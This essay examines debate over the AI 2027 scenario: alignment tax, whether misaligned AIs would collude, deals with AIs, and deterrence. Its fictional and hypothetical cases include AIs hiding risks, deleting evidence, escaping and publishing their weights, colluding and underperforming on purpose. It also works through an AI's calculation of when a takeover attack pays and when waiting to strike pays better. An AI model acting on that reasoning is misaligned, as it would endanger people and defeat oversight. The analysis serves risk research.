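Kokotajlo thinks that having several companies within three months of each other wouldn't be enough. At least one of their AIs would also have to be aligned, which he thinks unlikely in a race. Making an AI trustworthy takes time or money, or reduces its performance, and he expects this "alignment tax" to set a company back by more than three months. A company that starts one month behind and loses four months to alignment ends up five months behind. So the rivals most able to keep up with OpenBrain would be the ones that had taken as little care as OpenBrain.

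The follow-up scenario suggests where the tax comes from. By August 2027, the fictional company NeuroMorph uses 9 percent of its computing power for safety, compared with OpenBrain's 3 percent, leaving it about 6 percent less for everything else. If progress were proportional to computing power, NeuroMorph would lose only 11 days every six months.

For another company, Elaris Labs, the tax is much larger. Its AI reasons in text that people can read, while OpenBrain and NeuroMorph switch to "neuralese", which is more efficient but which people can't read. Elaris falls further behind despite its advantage in computing power. It catches up somewhat when its researchers use NeuroMorph's work on the inside of neural networks to train a neuralese model without the bad behavior they had seen before. So alignment research can reduce the tax. A government could also require every American company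 to take the same safety measures, so that careful companies didn't fall behind at home, though they could still fall behind China.

Having more companies might raise the chance that at least one aligns its AI. If each has an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent with three companies and 67 percent with five. But Abram Demski argued in the thread that even hundreds or thousands of top companies would be training AIs with similar methods on similar data. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 20 percent however many there were. By this reasoning, adding one company that trains its AI differently could help more than adding ten that use the usual methods.

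Davidson took Buterin's argument as a reason to be much happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment. Kokotajlo thinks it matters a great deal which company that is. He thinks misaligned weaker AIs may be acceptable, as long as the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned.

### Would misaligned AIs stick together?

If no company succeeds, people might still be able to play the AIs against each other. Lukas Finnveden doubted this because he thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils, as OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs do in the race ending.

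A commenter called GideonF suggested that an AI might do better by siding with people than by joining other AIs in a takeover. Three AIs that took over together might each get a third of all future resources. People could offer one of them 80 percent for helping to defeat the other two. Davidson pointed out that a single defector could inform on all the others. If each of three AIs independently had a 30 percent chance of defecting, the chance that at least one would defect is 66 percent. But AIs with similar training might all make the same decision.

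Finnveden favored offering deals to AIs but didn't think the deals would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected the AIs to find some way to communicate with each other. He also thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of the future, and that giving so much away would itself be a serious loss. As with debate, he doubted that people could always tell which AI to believe.

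Davidson replied that people might not have to offer much, depending on how much an AI wants. Suppose three AIs have a 60 percent chance of taking over, and people offer one of them 1 percent of future resources to help stop the others. That AI is 90 percent sure that people would win and hand over the promised share.

- **If it always wants more**, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, the deal is worth 0.9 percent of the future. Its share of the takeover is worth 20 percent on average, so it joins the takeover.
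- **If it is easily satisfied**, so that 1 percent of the future is worth 90 percent as much to it as a third, it should side with people. On a scale where a third of the future is worth 100, the deal is worth 81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and the takeover is worth 60.

Finnveden accepted this and said he had been thinking of AIs that want a lot of resources. Nobody knows whether a misaligned superintelligence would be like that.

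They also disagreed about whose promises an AI would believe. Davidson thought people had the advantage because they can make contracts under laws they are committed to upholding, while AIs planning to break the law and lie their way to power have less reason to trust each other. He compared those AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win. Finnveden replied that the AIs wouldn't rely on promises and would try to make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. Consensus-1 is an arrangement like this.

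Davidson noted that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden thought that an AI with modest wants might be happy with "a big bitcoin wallet", but that private individuals would struggle to give an AI lasting legal rights. He put the chance that people would make a generous offer below 50 percent, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, but that people might well not.

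Thane Ruthenis rejected such deals, arguing that people couldn't enforce them and that the AI would betray people once it no longer needed them. He is probably right about an AI that is already far beyond human control. A deal with a weaker AI is more promising, particularly if the AI offers information. If it revealed where another AI had hidden copies of itself, investigators could check, and they could still shut down the informer if it had lied.

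### Three companies instead of one

The AI Futures Project explored much of this in a follow-up scenario. Its author, credited only as Steven, wrote it during a research training program, with a lot of help from Kokotajlo and Lifland in deciding what happens. The scenario keeps AI 2027's dates but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris, that are only one month behind at the start of 2027.

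The competition brings powerful AI to the public early. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. The company finds that its AI had identified the risk but didn't report it. The public is furious, NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of computing power it spends on safety, and Congress funds research on controlling AI.

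Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain in September, as in AI 2027. This time it expects the staff to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent's AI, also misaligned, secretly starts working with the copy. When OpenBrain's safety memo leaks, the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has already deleted the most damaging evidence, and people find the results ambiguous. The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The White House then transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which has already merged with NeuroMorph.

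Agent-4 escapes and publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computers can run it. It tells foreign leaders that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. America offers other countries a share of its computing power and access to Elara-3 if they let inspectors search their data centers for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries refuse and start using Agent-4. Through them, it gains access to weapons, as DeepCent's AI already has in China.

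In late November, the two misaligned AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. After a crisis in which Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further American progress, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone if DeepCent's AI gets 50 percent of the rest of the universe and Agent-4 gets 25 percent. Elara-3 would look after the last 25 percent for America and its allies. The White House accepts the deal.

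This deal is very good for the misaligned AIs. Fighting would get them 10 percent of space on average, from a 10 percent chance of taking everything, while the deal gives them 75 percent for certain. People would keep 90 percent on average if they refused, but they would face a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and even a war they won would kill many of them. Christiano's list includes this problem too. A small group willing to destroy the world can demand an even split, and a majority that wants to survive can't make the same threat.

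The alliance between the misaligned AIs also fits Finnveden's view better than Davidson's. The AIs cooperate because neither can seize power alone. Neither informs on or otherwise betrays the other, and both eventually betray the governments that trusted them.

Steven's commentary compares the advantages of the two kinds of AI:

| Advantage | Who has it | Effect in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Aligned AI | Elara-3 only has to show that it is what it claims to be, while Agent-4 has to maintain a false story |
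| Human support | Aligned AI | America gives Elara-3 enough computing power to overtake its rivals |
| Willingness to cause harm | Misaligned AI | Agent-4 can exploit any field where attack is easier than defense |
| Freedom to act alone | Misaligned AI | Agent-4 helps criminals, so that governments turn to it for law enforcement, while Elara-3 would have to ask permission for anything like that |

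Steven thinks that if the misaligned AIs had had more time before Elara-3 passed them, they would eventually have taken over by exploiting whichever fields most favored attack. Buterin's program would reduce that advantage, because better air, vaccines and software would leave fewer such fields. The other advantages depend more on politics. Human support helps the aligned AI only if people work out which AI is aligned, and in this story the governments of Russia, India and Brazil get it wrong.

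The commentary draws other lessons that bear on Buterin's case. Having more companies increases the pressure to race, but it also leads to earlier releases that alert the public and to a wider variety of AIs. Steven gives little weight to the extra racing because OpenBrain already spends only 3 percent of its computing power on alignment in AI 2027. The benefits of good advice also compound, since governments that consult Elara-3 make better decisions, while those that consult its rivals get advice that quietly works against them. The inspections that the treaty depends on work only because people had invested in the technology beforehand, which supports preparing early.

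The story doesn't cleanly test whether competition protects people, because Steven also changed other assumptions. He made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, and he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he said that similar things often happen in the group's crisis exercises. He also admitted a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where Agent-4 doesn't resist being shut down.

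One reader doubted that four deaths in a hospital would change anyone's politics and guessed it would take about 10,000. If the reader is right, Elaris might still have built an aligned AI, but Washington might not have given it OpenBrain's computers.

### Can anyone write the story in which defense wins?

Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write his own scenario and gave him an outline: a page on defenses that people can start on today, a page on where events begin to differ from AI 2027, and one to three pages on how the misaligned AIs fail. He made the same challenge to Davidson after reading Davidson's case for deals with AIs.

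One of the thread's commenters took it up with a version in which household robots and military drones running on misaligned AI kill people, and Congress imposes safety tests. A struggling AI company then secretly releases a virus to hurt its competitors, and the resulting pandemic helps push America and China into a pause. Kokotajlo thought the story started somewhat plausibly but became implausible in early 2028. He replied that misaligned AIs aren't psychopaths, and that an AI that wanted power would do its job well, since murdering its owner would only get it shut down.

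He identifies a weakness in any story that relies on an early disaster to alert people to the danger. A careful AI would avoid causing one. The hospital deaths in Steven's scenario are more believable because a less advanced model causes them by taking a shortcut, not by plotting against anyone.

Neither story really meets the challenge. In both, people survive because governments shut down data centers, inspect each other's computers and sign treaties, and nobody stops an attack with cleaner air, a vaccine or verified software. The first page of Kokotajlo's outline should be the easiest to write, because respirators and filters already exist. The second is much harder, because it has to explain why governments would keep an independent supplier of AI when OpenBrain's products are better and officials believe they are safe.

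### Open models and a single dominant AI

If people need a rival AI nearly as strong as the leading one, anything that widens the leader's advantage makes them less safe. Buterin therefore criticizes several attitudes he finds among people who worry about AI, starting with hostility to open models.

Buterin thinks defense is hopeless only when nobody keeps up with the leader, so spreading the technology helps to maintain a balance of power. Opponents of open models often assume that defense is hopeless and conclude that people with good intentions must reach superintelligence before anyone else gets dangerous capabilities. Buterin adds that openness alone doesn't make it good to speed up the most advanced AI, but he supports Public AI and similar initiatives, which would give many people access to AI and let those who run infrastructure use it quickly for defense.

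Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open models becomes riskier. Another commenter, yonathan_arbel, was less comfortable. He pointed out that people already strip the safeguards from open models, and that the next big advance might need little enough computing power to run on a small cloud service.

In Steven's scenario, governments that run Agent-4 on their own machines can switch it off whenever they like, but they can't change its goals, and it refuses or underperforms when they ask for something that would hurt its plans. Open weights protect people from a supplier that might cut them off, but they don't make a misaligned model trustworthy. The case is much stronger for open models trained before AIs began to scheme, which could still run a virus detector or check software years later.

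Buterin also opposes the idea that American companies must race to beat China. He argues that if one country's dominance in AI is a danger rather than a safety margin, well-meaning people shouldn't join a leading company to help it win faster.

Kokotajlo thought he might disagree with only one item on Buterin's list, the one about how to defend. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He wants to make the world harder to attack rather than have a dominant power watch everyone for threats, partly because a powerful AI could turn that surveillance against the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo would also choose armor if he could, but he thinks it isn't always possible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armor. He would decide case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to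 make sure the most powerful AIs are aligned.

Both men oppose relying on a single dominant AI. Buterin objects that this removes the countermeasures people would need if its makers were wrong to think it aligned. He expects political pressure to tie such an AI closely to the military, which would make many alignment methods less effective. Even AI 2027's happier ending worries him, because humanity's survival would then depend on one superintelligent mind staying aligned.

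When another commenter asked whether this meant defense could hold, Kokotajlo said he thinks offense generally beats defense in AI. He wants countries to govern advanced AI together, which he said would be "one hegemon" only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, answered that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so he thought a binding global treaty was far off. *AI 2040*, the later plan from the AI Futures Project, relies instead on an agreement between America and China.

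They may disagree more about what to do without such an agreement. Davidson saw Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose merging the American companies into one project, a policy he believed Kokotajlo supported. In Steven's scenario the merger works out well because the president chooses Elaris. Suppose officials had a 70 percent chance of choosing the company with the aligned AI. A merger would then give people a 30 percent chance of having no aligned AI. Keeping the companies separate would guarantee them an aligned AI, but also a misaligned rival. Assuming that choosing correctly would make people safe, the merger would be better only if their chance of surviving with both AIs were below 70 percent. Better defenses would raise that chance, and so strengthen the case against a merger.

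## Is it enough for an attack to fail in part?

Buterin argues that an AI that already held a powerful position would have a strong reason not to attack if the attack were likely to fail even partly. He doesn't claim that people would win a war against a superintelligence. In the essay that Kokotajlo reposted, he accepts that a full biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous almost regardless of what people built beforehand.

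### When would an attack pay?

Suppose an AI values complete victory at 1 and its own destruction at 0. Let w be the value of its present position, f the value of what it would have left after a failed attack, and p the probability that an attack succeeds. Attacking is then worth p + (1 − p)f on average, which is more than w only when:

p > (w − f) / (1 − f)

If failure would leave the AI with nothing, f is 0 and the condition is p > w. The table shows how high the AI's chance of success must be in several invented cases.

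| The AI's situation | w | f | Attacks if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, and failure would destroy it | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| Powerful, and it would keep half its position after a failure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Powerful, and people could barely hit back | 0.6 | 0.55 | 11% |
| People are about to shut it down | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |

An AI with a 10 percent chance of success would attack only in the last case. Buterin's argument therefore works best for an AI with a lot to lose, and worst for one that people have just caught. Caution could backfire, because an AI that learns of a plan to shut it down has little reason left to behave. People could shut it down without warning, or offer it something in return for not attacking. An offer that raised w from 0.05 to 0.2 would deter an AI with a 10 percent chance of success.

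The third case is the most awkward for Buterin, because an attack can "partly fail" in different ways. If a disease kills half of humanity but the survivors cut the power to every data center, the AI has lost everything. If the survivors can only hide, the AI has lost almost nothing and has fewer people in its way, so f may be as high as w. Attacking is then worthwhile at any chance of success. Consensus-1 in 2030 is much closer to this second situation, since everyone in AI 2027 knows by then that the AIs could overpower them. Filters and respirators save lives, but to deter Consensus-1, people would also need some way to hurt it.

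Deterrence also depends on what the AI believes. A secret stock of respirators would protect people without discouraging an attack. Announcing the stock might discourage one, but the AI would then know what it had to get around.

### Would deterrence last?

The race ending includes a case where deterrence works. In December 2027, Agent-5 puts off a coup because people could probably still shut it down. The delay doesn't save anyone, because Agent-5 uses the time to make itself indispensable.

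The AI's present position is valuable partly because it lets the AI attack later. Suppose a coup in December 2027 would have a 60 percent chance of success, and an attack in 2030 would have a 95 percent chance. If there is a 10 percent chance that people discover the AI's goals in the meantime and shut it down, waiting gives the AI a 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, chance of success. The AI therefore waits, and people's chance of keeping control falls from 40 percent to 14.5 percent.

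A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* expected any side that was smarter but had fewer resources to make allies, deceive, hide and gather strength in secret. The commenter therefore found stories in which the AI starts a war from a weak position implausible. Consensus-1 also behaves this way, delaying its takeover while its odds improve.

Delay still helps if people use it to look for misalignment. If the chance of discovering it before 2030 were 40 percent instead of 10, waiting would be worth only 0.57 to the AI, so it would do better to attack at once. People would then face an earlier attack, but they would have a 40 percent chance against it, much better than 14 percent.

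*What if superintelligence is just weak?* argues that a sufficiently capable AI has to act fast because competing projects will soon produce rivals. A half-finished defense program could have the same effect. If new filters and sensors were going to cut the AI's chance of success from 70 to 30 percent over the next year, it would have a reason to strike this year. People would be safest with defenses they could install quickly, or had installed before any AI was strong enough to attack.

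To deter an AI permanently, human defenses would have to keep its chance of success low as its powers grew. That would be hard with a robot economy that doubles in less than a year.

### Surviving the attack and winning the war

Kokotajlo objected that a country could survive the first strike and still lose the war that might follow. His example was a France with an unhackable power grid. We can roughly estimate what it would face from the race ending, in which factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If output doubled each year, they would make more than 30 million by mid-2030. France has about 200,000 active military personnel. Even if only one robot in fifty were built to fight, the fighting robots would outnumber French troops three to one, and the factories would keep producing replacements.

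But France might not have to win. During the Cold War, French strategists argued that a small nuclear force could deter the Soviet Union by threatening more damage than conquering France was worth. A country whose submarines survived the first strike could make a similar threat against data centers. But this threat would be more convincing in 2027 than in 2030. By 2029, the militaries that the AIs advise have new missile interceptors, and by 2030 the robot economy has spread across such large parts of the ocean that a few missiles would destroy only a small part of it.

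Lukas Finnveden's idea of separate military AIs, discussed under local control, would do more to deter an attack. Suppose Consensus-1 expected to keep most of its position after a failed attack, with w at 0.6 and f at 0.5. It would attack if its chance of success were above 20 percent. If part of the American military ran on a different AI that stayed loyal and fought back, f might drop to 0, which would raise the threshold to 60 percent.

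Finnveden himself had doubts, because the separate AIs might all be misaligned and collude. He favored making collusion harder, which is one aim of research on AI control (ways to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned). But he thought that as AIs became more and more superhuman, it would be extremely hard to remove every opportunity to collude.

Kokotajlo also conceded that his gut feeling was that real events would be a lot less clean than AI 2027 describes, since history is usually messy and the team was under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He could imagine a messy war instead of a sudden biological strike. But he still thought humanity's prospects would be grim once the company and the government trusted a deceptive superintelligence, because the AIs would be "the superior player" and also have "the better hand of cards".

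The concession helps Buterin more than Kokotajlo allows. Wars are hard to predict, and an AI that cares so much about reliability should dislike them. If Consensus-1 expected a long war rather than a clean victory, it might wait longer, or settle for pushing people into a smaller part of the world. People would survive, though they would be worse off than if they had kept control.

### A method nobody has listed

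Buterin examines disease, hacking and persuasion and finds each far from certain to work. Abram Demski, a commenter, thought this was the wrong way to argue because a misaligned superintelligence would probably have a better method of killing people than any specific plan people could come up with. Cody Albert, another commenter, said that asking for the likely method meant asking the AI 2027 team to think like a superintelligence, which they can't do.

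The usual analogy is with chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people can't predict the chess program Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will beat them. Adler's review of the book explains that it separates hard calls from easy ones. Nobody can predict how each molecule in an ice cube will move as it melts, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt.

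The chess engine Stockfish has a rating of 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, but *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that it doesn't understand every position better than people do, and doesn't have to in order to win. By the same reasoning, an AI could have real weaknesses and still win a fight for control.

However, the analogy assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur played Stockfish with extra material. With an extra queen, he traded off the other pieces and won easily. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, they won two games each. When it was missing only a rook, Stockfish beat him easily.

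Skill at exploiting people also matters. Removing the queen was enough of a handicap for a program designed for even games, but it is too small for most people to beat LeelaQueenOdds, a bot that programmers have since trained specifically to play without its queen. In fast games, a typical International Master should still beat it, but a typical FIDE Master, one title lower, should lose.

To predict who will win a chess game, you need to know both how strong the players are and what pieces they have. Agent-5 in December 2027 is something like a grandmaster playing without a queen, because people can still switch it off. By 2030, Consensus-1 has more pieces as well as more skill, and Demski is right that nobody would need to know its next move to bet on it. His argument is much less convincing when applied to Agent-5 in 2027.

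It also gives little indication of how much each defense would help. An attacker presumably starts with its best method, so blocking that method lowers its chance of success unless another is just as good. Suppose an AI had four possible methods, with chances of success of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent. If people blocked the best three, an AI with a secure position worth 0.6 would no longer attack. Demski would reply that there is a fifth method that people don't know about, with a 99 percent chance of success, in which case blocking the others achieves nothing. That is possible, but it depends on how many excellent methods exist, not only on how clever the AI is.

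People can also defend against methods of attack they haven't listed. A respirator filters out particles nobody has identified, and a correct proof about a program covers inputs nobody has thought of. An unlisted method still has to get around whole classes of defense like these.

Viliam, the commenter who doubted that many people would prepare, thought the AI would combine several lines of attack. If defenders could stop each of three attacks 90 percent of the time, at least one would get through 27 percent of the time. But preparing several attacks also makes the attacker more likely to be caught. If each had a 10 percent chance of being exposed beforehand, people would discover at least one 27 percent of the time. Combining attacks therefore makes most sense for an AI that has nobody left to hide from, such as Consensus-1.

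### Could any evidence count against it?

A believer in unlisted methods can answer every new defense by saying that the AI would go around it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They object mainly to the book's claims about what AIs will want, which they say explain every observation, but only after the fact. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the outcome.

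*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply by the commenter S.K., argues that no existing model could take over or survive without people. An AI with bad goals would therefore gain nothing by attacking now, so its good behavior today is weak evidence that its goals are good. This is a reasonable defense of the claim about motives, but it also means reassuring evidence is hard to get until it might be too late.

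Claims about methods are easier to test. Experts could list every way they can think of to break into a hardened system, close them all, and then have successively stronger AIs attack it. Demski's argument would look stronger if each new model found a route that wasn't on the list, and weaker if models kept improving at other tasks but still couldn't break in.

There is some evidence on both sides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face support Demski's view, because after OpenAI blocked their earlier escape routes and resumed its tests, they escaped through another unknown flaw the next day. But they were attacking ordinary software. In the mid-2010s, DARPA gave professional hackers access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which used the verified seL4 kernel, and they failed to break into the rest. The hackers were human, so the experiment is weak evidence about a superintelligence,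 but it shows that experts can fail to breach a well-defended system even with access to part of it.

Gavin Runeblade, another commenter on Kokotajlo's repost, suspected that arguments about methods are really about how much smarter than people a superintelligence would be. He is partly right. Buterin's list of defenses will reassure someone who imagines an AI slightly better than the best human expert, but not someone who imagines one centuries ahead. But two people could also agree on how smart the AI would be and disagree about how much intelligence can achieve.

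### Limits on what intelligence can do

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects machines smarter than people within a decade and still thinks they would fail to take over. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he argues that intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence". He imagines a dry planet about to get rain. No amount of intelligence, he says, could predict exactly where its rivers and lakes would be in fifty years, because calculating the answer would take at least as long as the process itself. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Ball thinks it limits what anyone can predict about cells, ecosystems and economies.

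An AI would therefore have to run experiments, which take time and money. It would also need knowledge that isn't written down. At the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, no single employee knows how to do everything the company does. Ball concludes that a takeover would require too much capital, too many predictions about complex systems, too much hidden knowledge and too many steps where people are watching. He bases his argument on the combination of these obstacles.

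*What if superintelligence is just weak?* replies that an AI doesn't have to be omnipotent, only better than people. It asks readers to imagine a future where AI runs the military, the laboratories and most jobs. One commenter added that Ball's argument would also prove that humans could never cause human extinction. Another commenter, replying to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, pointed out that people don't need to predict the weather perfectly because they find ways to handle whatever comes. A good pinball player likewise keeps the ball where she can control it.

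The limits of some contests may also be easier to foresee than those of others. Davidmanheim observes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that superhuman chess is still chess and people can mostly follow it, but wonders whether intelligence in other fields could grow beyond human understanding. War and biology have many more possible moves than chess, but they also have the physical delays that Ball describes.

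The obstacles he describes are most convincing against a sudden takeover by an AI that has only just become superintelligent. They do much less to prevent the race ending, where people remove them one at a time. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the special economic zones. Agent-5 has laboratories and two years to use them. Within months it learns everything of consequence in OpenBrain and the American government, and its own products do much of the monitoring.

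One of Ball's limits would still apply in 2030. Consensus-1 could test parts of its plan, but it couldn't test a silent epidemic on eight billion people without starting one. However clever it was, it would have to rely on a model of how the disease spreads and how people react, and unfamiliar filters, sensors and local quarantine rules would make that model less reliable. The attack might still succeed, but a cautious AI would have reason to expect surprises.

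### Which stage would the defenses have to affect?

Consensus-1 kills people in mid-2030, about 30 months after AI 2027 says humans probably lost their last chance to keep control. A defense that works only against the killing therefore comes very late. The table lists what the misaligned AIs still need at each stage and what might deny it to them.

| Stage | What the AIs still need | What might deny it to them |
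|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | For nobody to switch them off | Better tests of alignment, officials who can resist persuasion, a working shutdown system |
| 2028 | Money, workers and permission to build | An independent rival AI, limits on the special economic zones |
| 2029 | A deal between the American and Chinese AIs, and control of both militaries | Separate military AIs, inspectors with their own tools |
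| Mid-2030 | A way to kill nearly everyone before they can react | Clean air, virus detection, respirators, drone defenses |

Buterin's proposal to give officials personal AI belongs in the first row, and his support for spreading AI widely belongs in the second. But the biological defenses he describes in most detail matter mainly in the fourth, when governments are already following Consensus-1's advice.

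The defenses would also have to survive until then. A filter that lasts a year would need replacing twice in 30 months, under building rules that officials wrote on an AI's advice. Consensus-1 wouldn't have to attack a network of virus sensors if it could persuade a ministry to cancel the maintenance contract. Defenses that need no upkeep, such as respirators in people's cupboards, would last better than those that depend on a city budget.

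Barnett and colleagues object to drawing a sharp line between a time when people can correct an AI and a time when they can't. They compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long period in this middle range, during which people can notice problems and fix them. The longer that period lasts, the less it matters that a defense takes years to install. S.K. replies that OpenBrain also improves its models step by step, from Agent-0 to Agent-4, and that nobody notices Agent-3's misalignment along the way. Gradual progress gives people more chances to notice a problem but doesn't ensure that they will.

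If deterrence did hold in 2030, people would survive under an AI that they couldn't remove. Many would consider this far better than extinction but still not a success. People's survival would also depend on Consensus-1 staying deterred, and it could take as long as it liked to improve its odds.

### Armor the sheep or hunt the wolves?

These differences in timing also bear on Buterin's preference for "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves". He is responding to discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some future technology might make it easy to destroy civilization. People who discuss it often assume that only a dominant power watching everyone could prevent such destruction. Buterin replies that this approach can't work in a world without a dominant power, and he mentions the security dilemma, in which one country's safety measures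 frighten others into arming. The arms buildup in the race ending is an extreme case, because an AI on each side encourages the fear.

Kokotajlo's comparison with catching murderers fits late 2027 quite well. People could still have shut down Agent-4 then, much as police can lock up a suspect, and this would have protected everyone more cheaply than refitting every building.

The comparison with policing fits 2030 badly. Police can usually arrest a murderer because the state is much stronger than he is, but nobody in the race ending is stronger than Consensus-1. Police also mostly arrive after the crime. A country can survive a few unsolved murders, but not even one AI that kills everyone before it is caught. If there were 100 dangerous AIs and inspectors had a 99 percent chance of catching each one in time, the chance of missing at least one would be 63 percent.

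Societies already use both protection and enforcement, with locks as well as police. Using both makes sense for AI too, but finding and stopping dangerous AI has to come first, while people can still switch it off. Defenses could then protect people from a weaker AI that inspectors had missed, as long as the strongest AI wasn't in charge of maintaining those defenses.
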